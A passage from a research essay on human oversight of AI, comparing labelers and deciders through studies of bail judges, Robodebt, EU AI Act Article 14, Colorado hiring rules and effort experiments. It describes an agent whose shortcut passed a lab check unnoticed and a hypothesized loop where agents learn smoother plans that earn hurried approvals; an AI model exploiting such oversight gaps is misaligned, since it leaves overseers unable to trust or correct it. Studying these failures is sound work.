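Pooling would matter less if deciders were reliable, but the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that they often aren't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, many of which require a person to make the final decision or be able to override the algorithm. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that they defer to algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right. Such policies can then do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

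Part of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen, in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that seeing the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions in some conditions. No defendant's freedom depended on the answers, so the experiments varied the information people had but not their authority.

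Later evidence from people with real authority is harder to dismiss. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so a judge didn't look worse merely for being more lenient. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events, detaining more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

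People with the legal power to correct a biased system may not use that power well, either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. The professionals followed an AI that took gender and nationality into account as often as one that didn't, even though the researchers had warned those using the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the participants were deciders, with small real payments at stake, and the researchers varied the advice they received.

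There are good replies to Green. The other 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it didn't have, so an agency might benefit from finding such people and giving them more authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the evidence mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors. It argues that oversight can work if the person has the power to change something that matters, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk.

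None of these studies compared deciders with labelers. They show that authority isn't enough for good oversight, but not that people judge better without it. Green recommends that agencies show evidence in advance that their form of oversight works, and then submit it to public review. Green doesn't propose replacing deciders with labelers, but does suggest having people record a judgment before they see the algorithm's, and testing the overseers themselves. Both changes would make deciders work more like labelers.

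Labelers are clearly easier to test than deciders. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up for trial. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate this, and could do so only because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. A company can test its labelers by giving them more gold items, which are items whose correct labels are already known.

### Labels that arrive too late

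The obvious objection is that labeling a response doesn't stop it from causing harm. Five people may agree on Friday that the cleaning advice was dangerous, after the user mixed the chemicals on Monday. Green acknowledges that review after the fact can come too late. Sterz and colleagues' account implies that someone who can only watch a risk unfold isn't an effective overseer of that case, however accurate her judgment.

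Defenders of labeling reply that labeling and deciding serve different purposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person stops or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which uses data collected over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who notices that the AI's accuracy is drifting is doing systemic oversight. Having someone approve every output is also slow, and under a heavy workload approval tends to become routine.

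Sampling can find a recurring fault quickly, but not before it can do harm. A chatbot might send 100,000 replies a day, 100 of which contain the same dangerous mistake. If labelers check a random 1,000 replies a day and always recognize the mistake when they see it, they have a 63% chance of finding it on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. By the end of the third day, about 300 users have received the bad advice. That may be tolerable when the mistake is a clumsy tone or a wrong date, but not when it is advice that could expose someone to toxic gas.

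For urgent cases, the company therefore needs escalation, in which software holds replies that look risky and sends them to a decider. Some evidence suggests that this puts people where they are needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* routed items to people when the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of those 122 items. A decider with a queue like that has far more reason to look carefully than one who sees five dangerous replies in a thousand. However, she won't see the mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

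Labelers could help catch those mistakes if they saw some replies before users did and the company dropped the majority rule. If each of five labelers notices a subtle hazard 40% of the time, and a single flag is enough to hold the reply, they catch it 92% of the time, compared with 32% under the majority rule. But there would also be more false alarms. If each labeler also flags 10% of harmless replies, the company would hold 41% of them. The company would also lose some of the separation between measurement and decision, because a labeler whose flag holds a reply keeps a user waiting, and her manager may ask why she flags so many harmless ones.

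## The view that working conditions matter more than the role

On the view that working conditions matter most, good oversight depends on how much overseers can see, what they can change, and whether they are free to spend time on a doubtful case or annoy a manager over it.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues give the most careful version of this view. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to reduce it. They wrote mainly about people who supervise running systems, but note that their definition fits many other roles in building and using AI.

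In a hypothetical case, a decider has to clear 1,200 held replies in an eight-hour shift, which leaves her 24 seconds for each. A labeler judges 60 items in the same time, so he has eight minutes for each. He can also see the user's whole conversation and look things up in a chemistry handbook.

The decider has *causal power*, the ability to make a difference to the risk, because her button blocks the reply. The labeler has none over this reply and only a little over the chatbot's future replies. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. The labeler has a pseudo-option if the buyer throws away his batch of labels, and so does the decider if her manager reverses every block.

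The labeler has better *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. In 24 seconds, the decider may recognize the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, but she doesn't have time to look up a less familiar mixture.

*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying focused on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and finds the work so dull that they can't keep their mind on it. In a similar case in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators also faulted Uber's design, which did too little to ensure she watched the road. Our decider and labeler both do repetitive work, so either could lose focus in the same way.

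Lastly, a person needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A bonus for clearing replies quickly would weaken these intentions in a decider, and so would scoring a labeler on how often she agrees with colleagues.

An effective overseer needs all four. By this definition, neither person oversees the reply effectively if the danger is subtle, because she probably won't notice it and he can't stop it.

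### Authority without time or backing

The EDPS adopts the same four conditions, and its case studies describe organizations that gave people the authority to oversee a system but little else they needed to do it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

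Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients reported with their tax records. Where the two differed, it often sent a debt notice. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set targets for how many notices went out.

Both cases are good evidence that authority isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about which condition matters most. In Poland the workload, training, guidance and managers' attitudes were all bad, and neither case includes a comparison with people who had time but no authority.

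Giving reviewers more time wouldn't fix everything. The EDPS points out that in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, human resources and banking professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with those priorities could still approve the wrong outcome after studying a case at length.

The EDPS recommends stable contracts, fair wages and enough time for each judgment. Judging whether a driver in a photo is breaking the law, for example, takes longer than checking that the photo shows someone driving. The EDPS contrasts these conditions with those of social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors and have seconds to assess violent material. These moderators can decide real cases, yet they work under conditions that people usually associate with low-paid labeling.

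### Responsibility without control

Seeing enough is even harder when the AI is an agent, a system that turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene in time only if they know the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. Developers have mostly worked on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. In one test, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

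Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps, and a decider who saw only the final numbers would have approved them.

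These researchers were much closer to data sources than to deciders, because they were measuring the agent's performance and no live case depended on their verdict. The episode therefore gives some support to the view that labelers can do careful work. But it is only one episode, and scientists have a professional interest in sound methods that a contractor may not share.

When people have responsibility but can't see or control enough, they may end up in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. They take the blame for a failure that others largely caused, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh describe such people as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". The decider with 24 seconds per reply could easily end up there, since she will be on record as having pressed "approve". On Sterz and colleagues'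 account, she isn't morally responsible for a danger she had no chance to recognize, but the company may still blame her.

Passi and Singh want organizations to decide in advance who may stop an agent, cancel its access or make it redo the work, and to give those people the time, training and staff to use that authority.

### How approving can wear people down

The decider's conditions may also get worse as she works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who leave a task to an AI gradually lose the skill to check it. Giving overseers more authority can therefore make oversight worse if it means hundreds of extra approval requests. However, this is a position paper, and some of its evidence is about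 people who use AI, for example to write essays, rather than people whose job is to check it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how a decider can become a data source without noticing. A tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it. The agent then learns to write smoother plans, which give the next user less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. If it does happen, a hurried approval does harm both in the case at hand and through training.

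Their remedies would bring some of the better features of labeling into deciders' work. An organization can plant known errors in an agent's output, much like gold items, and give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. It can check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. It can also drop targets for output volume and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

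### How the law tests working conditions

Lawmakers have started to turn conditions like these into requirements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies to design high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as the circumstances warrant, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
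- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system, with a button or in some similar way

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

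Sterz and colleagues compared these provisions with their own conditions. They find that the provisions cover causal power and epistemic access well but include hardly anything on fitting intentions. They also find the provisions uneven, with a concrete stop button next to a vague duty to understand the system's limits, and they expect that courts will have to work out what "effective" means. Neither the provisions nor the conditions mention time. The decider with 24 seconds per reply could have a working button, a training certificate and full authority, and her employer might argue that nothing more was needed. A court could answer that oversight at that speed isn't effective. Labelers who produce training data, whom Goldenfein would class as supply chain inputs, fall outside Article 14 because it concerns oversight of a system in use.

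Colorado regulates the review itself in more detail. A state law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 protects job applicants, among others, and covers automated technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", in the words of the Colorado General Assembly. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the law applies only if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. An employer might therefore hope to avoid the law by saying that a recruiter made the final choice.

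The rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026 make this difficult. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that Rule 6.2 presumes a score, rank or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence about the person who decided, including whether she independently analyzed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own view.

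Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who interviews the candidates, reviews their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't. A rejected applicant can also ask for a human review, in which AI "may not assist", and the employer has 45 days to complete it.

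The rules come close to testing Sterz and colleagues' conditions directly, and they explicitly mention time. Their test of independence is less convincing. Evidence that an employer decided against the AI's output counts in the employer's favor, but a good reviewer will usually agree with an accurate AI. An employer could also reject a few recommendations just to build a record. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied freely overrode an algorithm, and most of them did worse than it did.

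The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. According to Staney, the rules were not yet final in early December 2026, and a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### If authority is one of the conditions

Sterz and colleagues count causal power among their conditions, but they need not be conceding that labelers make weaker overseers. A judgment can't prevent harm unless somebody acts on it, which is hardly controversial. Someone can accept that and still reject the claim that people judge more carefully when their own judgment takes effect.

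Some made-up numbers make the difference clearer. Let d be the probability that a reviewer notices a fault, and s the probability that a fault gets stopped once the reviewer has noticed it. The probability that the reviewer prevents the harm is then

s × d

The hurried decider stops every fault she notices, so s is 1, but if she notices only 30% of subtle faults, she prevents 30% of the harm. The labeler notices 90%, but if nobody sees his labels until next month, s is 0 and he prevents none of it. Suppose the company instead holds each reply until he has judged it and sends his warnings to a decider, who acts on 60% of them. Then s is 0.6, and his work prevents 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the harm, although he still decides no cases himself.

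Anyone who thinks authority makes people careful will object to the 90%. They would expect a labeler who knows his answer won't decide anything to finish in one of his eight minutes and miss roughly what a hurried labeler would. If working conditions matter more, he'll use most of the time and catch far more.

Both sides expect the decider with 24 seconds to miss a lot. They disagree about whether she would do better than a labeler with the same time and information. If authority motivates people, she should do better, perhaps by concentrating harder or by letting the queue grow while she checks something. If conditions matter more, the two should do about equally well. The Polish and Australian cases can't show which side is right, because everyone in them had formal authority.

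Sterz and colleagues give some support to the opposing view that the role matters more. They cite research on job design which found that people are more motivated when they have autonomy, feel that the task matters and get feedback on results. Labeling can easily lack all three. A labeler may follow fixed instructions and never learn what came of his answers, so working without authority could weaken his intentions even if he has plenty of time. A company could supply two of the three without making him a decider, by telling him which faults he caught and what changed as a result. If he then became as careful as a decider, lack of authority would not have been the problem.

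The view that working conditions matter most also risks being unfalsifiable. If a labeler with ample time, information and pay still did worse than a decider, defenders of the view could say that the labeler lacked fitting intentions, with his poor results as their only evidence. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure intentions separately from performance, or agree before the experiment on which working conditions are good enough.

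## Whether authority and purpose change how hard people work

Unlike the Polish and Australian cases, an experiment can give authority to some people but not others and compare their effort. Researchers can also hold authority constant and change only what people believe their work is for. Having authority seems to make people try harder than their pay justifies, while a worthy purpose mostly leads them to do more work without doing it much better.

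### A card game about authority

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game, which students in Zurich played for money. Two players, a principal and an agent, see 36 cards on a screen, and one card determines what both earn. One card is face up and pays each player 10 points. The other 35 are face down. They are a red card worth 40 points to the principal, a blue card worth 40 points to the agent, and 33 white cards worth nothing to either. The principal also gets either 20 or 35 points from the blue card, and the agent gets either 20 or 35 from the red one, depending on the version of the game. A face-down card picked at random will probably earn both players nothing, so they need to find out which card is which.

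The principal starts with the right to pick the card and may hand that right to the agent. Each player then privately chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is their percentage chance of seeing what every card is worth. An effort of 50 costs about 6 points and an effort of 100 costs 25 (the formula is 25e², where e is the effort as a fraction). The player without the right to pick can recommend a card, and the other player then chooses.

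Players in charge mostly used recommendations when they had nothing better to go on. Principals who had seen the cards always picked the red one, and those who hadn't followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time. As in the original model, an agent without authority therefore gains from seeing the cards only if the principal hasn't. In that case the blue card earns the agent 30 points more than the face-up card. If the principal's effort is E, a little more effort is worth 30(1 − E) to the agent and costs 50e. The two are equal when

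e = 0.6(1 − E)

An agent who expects the principal to choose 55 should choose 27, or 25 because the game allows only multiples of five. An agent in charge can pick the blue card whenever she has seen it, so she should choose about 55 if each player gets 20 points from the other's card.

In nearly all sessions, each agent chose an effort level for being in charge and one for not being in charge, before learning which would apply. The results therefore can't be due to harder-working people ending up in charge. The table compares the agents' average effort with the effort that would have earned them the most, given how hard they expected the principal to try.

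| Points from the other player's card (agent / principal) | In charge: most profitable effort | In charge: actual effort | Not in charge: most profitable effort | Not in charge: actual effort | Chose zero when not in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 55.8 | 68.3 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 49% |
| 35 / 35 | 45.3 | 58.7 | 24.6 | 26.5 | 29% |
| 35 / 20 | 49.1 | 68.1 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 39% |
| 20 / 35 | 56.2 | 65.1 | 18.4 | 17.3 | 50% |

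Agents chose between 32 and 54 points more effort when they were in charge. Money explains most of that difference, since the most profitable effort also rises by 21 to 38 points. The remaining 10 to 18 points come mainly from agents in charge, who put in more effort than was most profitable. Agents without authority averaged close to the most profitable level in three of the four versions and clearly below it in the first. If labelers and deciders behave like these students, a typical labeler puts in roughly the effort the pay justifies and a decider puts in more.

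However, these averages combine very different choices by the agents without authority. Depending on the version, between 29% and 50% of their choices were zero, which almost never made financial sense. An effort of 5 costs only 0.06 points, and it raises the agent's expected earnings by about half a point (0.05 × 0.34 × 30) if the principal chooses 66, the average in the first version. A smaller group regularly chose more than was profitable, which pulled the average back up. The agents who chose zero put in about as much effort as the others when they were in charge, so they don't seem to have been lazy or confused. Fehr and colleagues conclude that a lack of authority strongly discourages a minority of people and leaves the rest mostly unaffected.

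Their explanation is that someone who works out the right answer and then watches another person choose differently may regret the effort, and choosing zero effort prevents this. In a longer version of the game, Fehr and colleagues asked principals to rate two situations with the same payoff. In both, the principal had handed over the right to pick and the agent had chosen the blue card. Principals gave an average rating of 5.97 out of 7 when they hadn't seen the cards, but 4.59 when they had seen them and the agent had overruled them.

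Principals were also reluctant to give up authority, handing it over in only about 40% of the rounds in which doing so would have earned them more. In another version, a principal who gave up the right to pick could neither look at the cards nor make a recommendation, so the agent had nothing to overrule. Principals handed over authority 67% of the time in that version, compared with 41% in a similar one where the agent could overrule them.

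If regret is the reason, the result may not carry over well to labeling. A labeler who marks the bleach reply as dangerous rarely learns whether anyone ignored his label, so he has less to regret. He also has nothing like a favorite card, since he and the company both want to keep users safe. The result seems more relevant to a reviewer who sends warnings to a manager and sees the manager dismiss them.

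### When a judgment is only advice

The game comes close to comparing binding judgments with advisory ones, because players in charge made the choice and the others could only recommend. But the right to choose also changed how much a player could earn from effort. Fehr and colleagues therefore calculated the most profitable effort in each role and compared players' actual effort with it. A cleaner design would pay advisers and deciders the same amount for each correct answer and change only whether the answer takes effect.

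The size of an adviser's influence matters too. In the first version of the game, the principal failed to see the cards about a third of the time, so a good recommendation had roughly a one-in-three chance of determining the outcome. A single label usually has far less influence. If people adjusted their effort in proportion to their influence, labelers would hardly try.

The students didn't adjust their effort in proportion to their influence. When an agent without authority expected the principal's effort to be 10 points lower, the agent's own recommendation became more likely to count, and the most profitable effort rose by 6 points. Actual effort rose by only 1.6 points. Principals who had given up authority responded more, by 3.8 points, but still less than was profitable. People in this game seem to have cared much more about whether they were in charge than about how much influence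 they had. If so, the drop from one-in-three to one-in-a-thousand influence may matter less than the formula implies. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between roles, though, because the researchers didn't assign the players' expectations.

Effort in the game was also just a number that players typed in and paid for. They didn't have to read long replies or stay alert through hours of dull work, so the experiment didn't measure how authority affects attention.

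### What people hear about the purpose of their work

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) varied the stated purpose of a labeling job but not the authority behind it. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were part of an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image.

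One group watched a training video that thanked them and explained that they were helping cancer researchers find tumor cells. A second group watched a video with the same instructions, but it called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. A third group also watched the second video, but first saw a warning that nobody would record their labels. They had to acknowledge this again in a quiz before starting.

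| | Heard it helped tumor research | Heard no purpose | Heard their labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the center | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.49 for discarded labels, $1.41 for no purpose, $1.34 for tumor research | | |

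The tumor story made people more likely to start and more willing to continue as the pay fell, but it had no clear effect on their accuracy. The warning barely changed how many images people labeled, but they labeled them less carefully. When Chandler and Kapelner counted every image equally and adjusted for the workers' countries, the share of cells marked within two pixels was 7.2 percentage points lower in the warned group than in the group told no purpose. The gap in the table is only 3.7 points because the table counts every worker equally. The difference suggests that much of the careless work came from people who labeled a lot of images.

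The measure is strict, since a mark three pixels off-center counts as a miss. The real effect of the warning could still be larger than 7 points, because more people in the warned group left before labeling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume they would have done worse work than those who stayed.

The loss of purpose may not have caused the drop. The warning also removed accountability, because people who know that nobody will keep their labels know that nobody will check them either. The workers' ratings support the accountability explanation. Among those who finished the job, workers who saw the warning rated its meaningfulness at 3.44 out of 5, which was not significantly different from the 3.54 given by workers who were told no purpose. Those who were told about tumors rated it at 4.37. However, workers who found the job pointless may have left before the survey.

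The group that saw the warning is also a good test of the idea that effort depends on influence. They knew that their work was useless and their influence was zero, so the formula e = q·b/c gives an effort of zero. Yet they stayed mostly careful, marking 88% of the cells within five pixels of the center. They may have kept going out of habit, or they may have worried that sloppy work would cost them their pay.

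Real labelers are usually between the second and third groups. They know that a company wants their labels, but not whether it will use any particular batch. Lambert describes buyers who expect to throw away many of the early batches, which suggests that some labelers would be right to doubt that theirs will be used. Judging by this experiment, labelers who learned this might work less precisely, particularly if they also concluded that nobody was checking.

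Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term work, such as temporary jobs, but not to long-term employment. Their experiment is therefore more informative about contractors who label data than about salaried deciders.

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) had earlier varied how meaningful simple tasks seemed while keeping the task and the wage the same. In one experiment, described in the blog post *Looking for Meaning in Lego* (2008), 40 male Harvard undergraduates worked with Lego, half of them in a condition named after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll the same boulder uphill forever. Across the experiments, people in the less meaningful conditions consistently demanded much higher pay to keep working.

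That result is about how much work people are willing to do, but how carefully they do it matters more for oversight. A company will soon notice if labelers quit and can offer them more money, but it may not notice if they stay and stop paying attention.

### Volunteers who heard they were helping machine learning

Nobody in those experiments heard that their work would train an AI. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, came closer to the labeler's situation. They emailed 3,300 members of Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists classify images, and invited them to classify photos of rangeland in northern Kenya. A third of the emails added that contributions would help "the advancement of crowd science and machine-learning algorithms". Another third said volunteers would replace paid student assistants and save the researchers time. The rest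 had neither message. The project pages they then visited differed in the same way.

Each photo came with six questions, such as whether it contained trees, shrubs or animals. Volunteers who had read about machine learning answered all six correctly for 49% of photos, compared with 35% for those who had read neither message. The machine learning group also classified fewer photos, and the groups did similar amounts of accurate work.

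This is some evidence against the view that people become careless when they learn that they are data sources. But only 197 of the 3,300 volunteers took part, and Lyons and Zhang couldn't tell whether the message made people more careful or attracted more careful people. The message also presented machine learning as a good cause. An employer might tell a contractor much the same thing, that each rating is one of thousands of inputs to a statistical model, but it would probably sound less inspiring.

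Paid labelers may resent the role more than volunteers do. *Paintings, Not Noise* (Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche, 2024) cites a common claim that people dislike it when a machine-learning system treats them as an "oracle", or a mere source of answers. It also cites interviews in which labelers called their work boring, repetitive and never-ending. The paper's own experiment varied the order in which 176 online workers labeled items, so it doesn't test whether resenting the role makes people less careful.

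### Working beside an AI

People with the final say may also work less hard when an AI has already suggested an answer, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations. The recruiters judged the applicants' math ability, according to a description quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). The data came from an international test of adult skills, so presumably nobody's job depended on the recruiters' judgments.

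In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did worse than recruiters with a poorer one, Big Think reports. Agarwal and colleagues put the reduction in effort at nearly 40%. The experiment varied the quality of the AI but not the recruiters' authority or the purpose of their work, so it shows that effort can fall substantially without any change in role.

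Agarwal and colleagues found a milder effect in their own fact-checking experiment, which they updated in August 2026. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $20. When the AI rated a statement as certainly true, people spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI rated it 50-50.

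In a second experiment, each person judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without them. Seeing the estimates reduced effort by around a tenth overall, measured either by time or by how often people looked things up. People spent about seven seconds less per statement when the AI's estimate that the statement was true was above 75%, but only one second less when the estimate was uncertain.

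Some of this drop in effort is sensible, because checking an AI's answer that is almost certainly right will rarely change anything, and a careful person might reasonably save her time for harder cases. The lost effort also did little damage in this experiment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own findings, leaving aside what the AI told them, pointed to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often. The loss was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements the AI was confident were false.

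Overconfidence did more harm. People gave too much weight to what they had found themselves, and 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. They spent less time on cases where the AI was confident, but still overruled it often enough that they would have done better by copying its answers. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

The best arrangement let the AI decide cases where it put the probability of truth below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the rest. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

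| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so people judged the uncertain cases about as well without the AI's estimates, although they received a slightly narrower range of cases in the last row. This fits the argument that an organization could collect independent judgments from labelers on hard cases, without showing them the AI's estimates, and lose little accuracy.

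These experiments used GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but their help would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. People in such a system would have less reason to make an effort, whatever their authority, because they could rarely improve on the AI's answer.

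Agarwal and colleagues varied what participants could see and which cases reached them. They didn't vary authority or purpose, and they paid participants for accuracy throughout. A company might therefore get more effort from its reviewers by changing which cases they review, without changing their role.

### A bonus for teaching an AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to check an AI that knew more than they did. Each of the 192 participants answered four hard questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned an AI about the problem and then gave a final answer. They knew the AI was usually but not always right.

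The researchers later had an AI imitate each participant's way of questioning. If this raised the AI's accuracy on 72 similar questions by at least 10 percentage points, the participant would earn a £6 bonus on top of a payment of about £18. Only some participants, chosen at random, knew about the bonus while they worked, and so also knew that an AI would learn from what they did.

Knowing this did not significantly change how often people were right or how confident they were in the correct answer. Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Nobody won the bonus, although one participant's conversations raised the AI's accuracy to 84.9%, just short of the target.

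Recchia and colleagues changed two things at once, so their result doesn't show that people are indifferent to becoming data sources. The chance of a bonus may have encouraged people, and knowing that they were training an AI may have discouraged them, so the two effects could have canceled out. The bonus was also small, hard to win and tied to their questioning, so it may not have motivated anyone to think harder about the answers.

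The experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect. If half the participants knew about the bonus, each group gave 384 answers, and a difference of less than about six percentage points could have been due to chance. To separate the two influences, researchers would need another group, told that an AI will imitate them but offered no bonus, and probably many more participants.

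## Whether deciders stay more alert than labelers

Most people in those experiments had something to find on every item, such as a cell to mark or a statement to check. Someone who checks a chatbot's replies for dangerous advice usually finds none but has to stay alert for it. She can work hard all day and still miss a dangerous reply, so a role that keeps people working hard may not keep them vigilant.

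### Counting hits and false alarms

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items she flags. Suppose 10 replies in a batch of 1,000 are dangerous and the rest are harmless. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 8 of the dangerous replies and about 50 of the harmless ones. Although she is quite good at the job, only about one in seven of her warnings is right.

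Her performance could change in different ways over a long shift.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous replies caught, on average | Harmless replies flagged | Replies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the shift | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 94.9% |
| Later, if she has become reluctant to flag | 56% | 1% | 5.6 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Later, if her attention has slipped | 56% | 5% | 5.6 | 50 | 94.6% |
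| If she approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

Approving everything still gives the highest accuracy. The two middle rows have the same hit rate, but for different reasons. Psychologists separate them with *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each reply gives the reviewer an impression of danger, stronger on average for dangerous replies, and that she flags any reply whose impression passes her threshold. If the impressions from dangerous and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centers of the curves is

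d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. At the start of the shift, d′ is about 2.5. It stays there if she has only raised her threshold for flagging, because she can still tell the replies apart as well as before, but it falls to 1.8 if her attention has slipped.

A decider who knows that every flag keeps a user waiting may require stronger evidence before flagging than a labeler does. She would then catch fewer faults even if she were just as alert, and anyone who compared only the number of misses would wrongly conclude that she was paying less attention.

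Vigilance can also fall while people feel they are trying as hard as ever. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centered with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight trials. Half had a computer aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups reported trying equally hard.

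The students knew the aid was fallible and even underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The aid helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the others to about 84. But the students' attention lapsed when the aid failed and they were needed.

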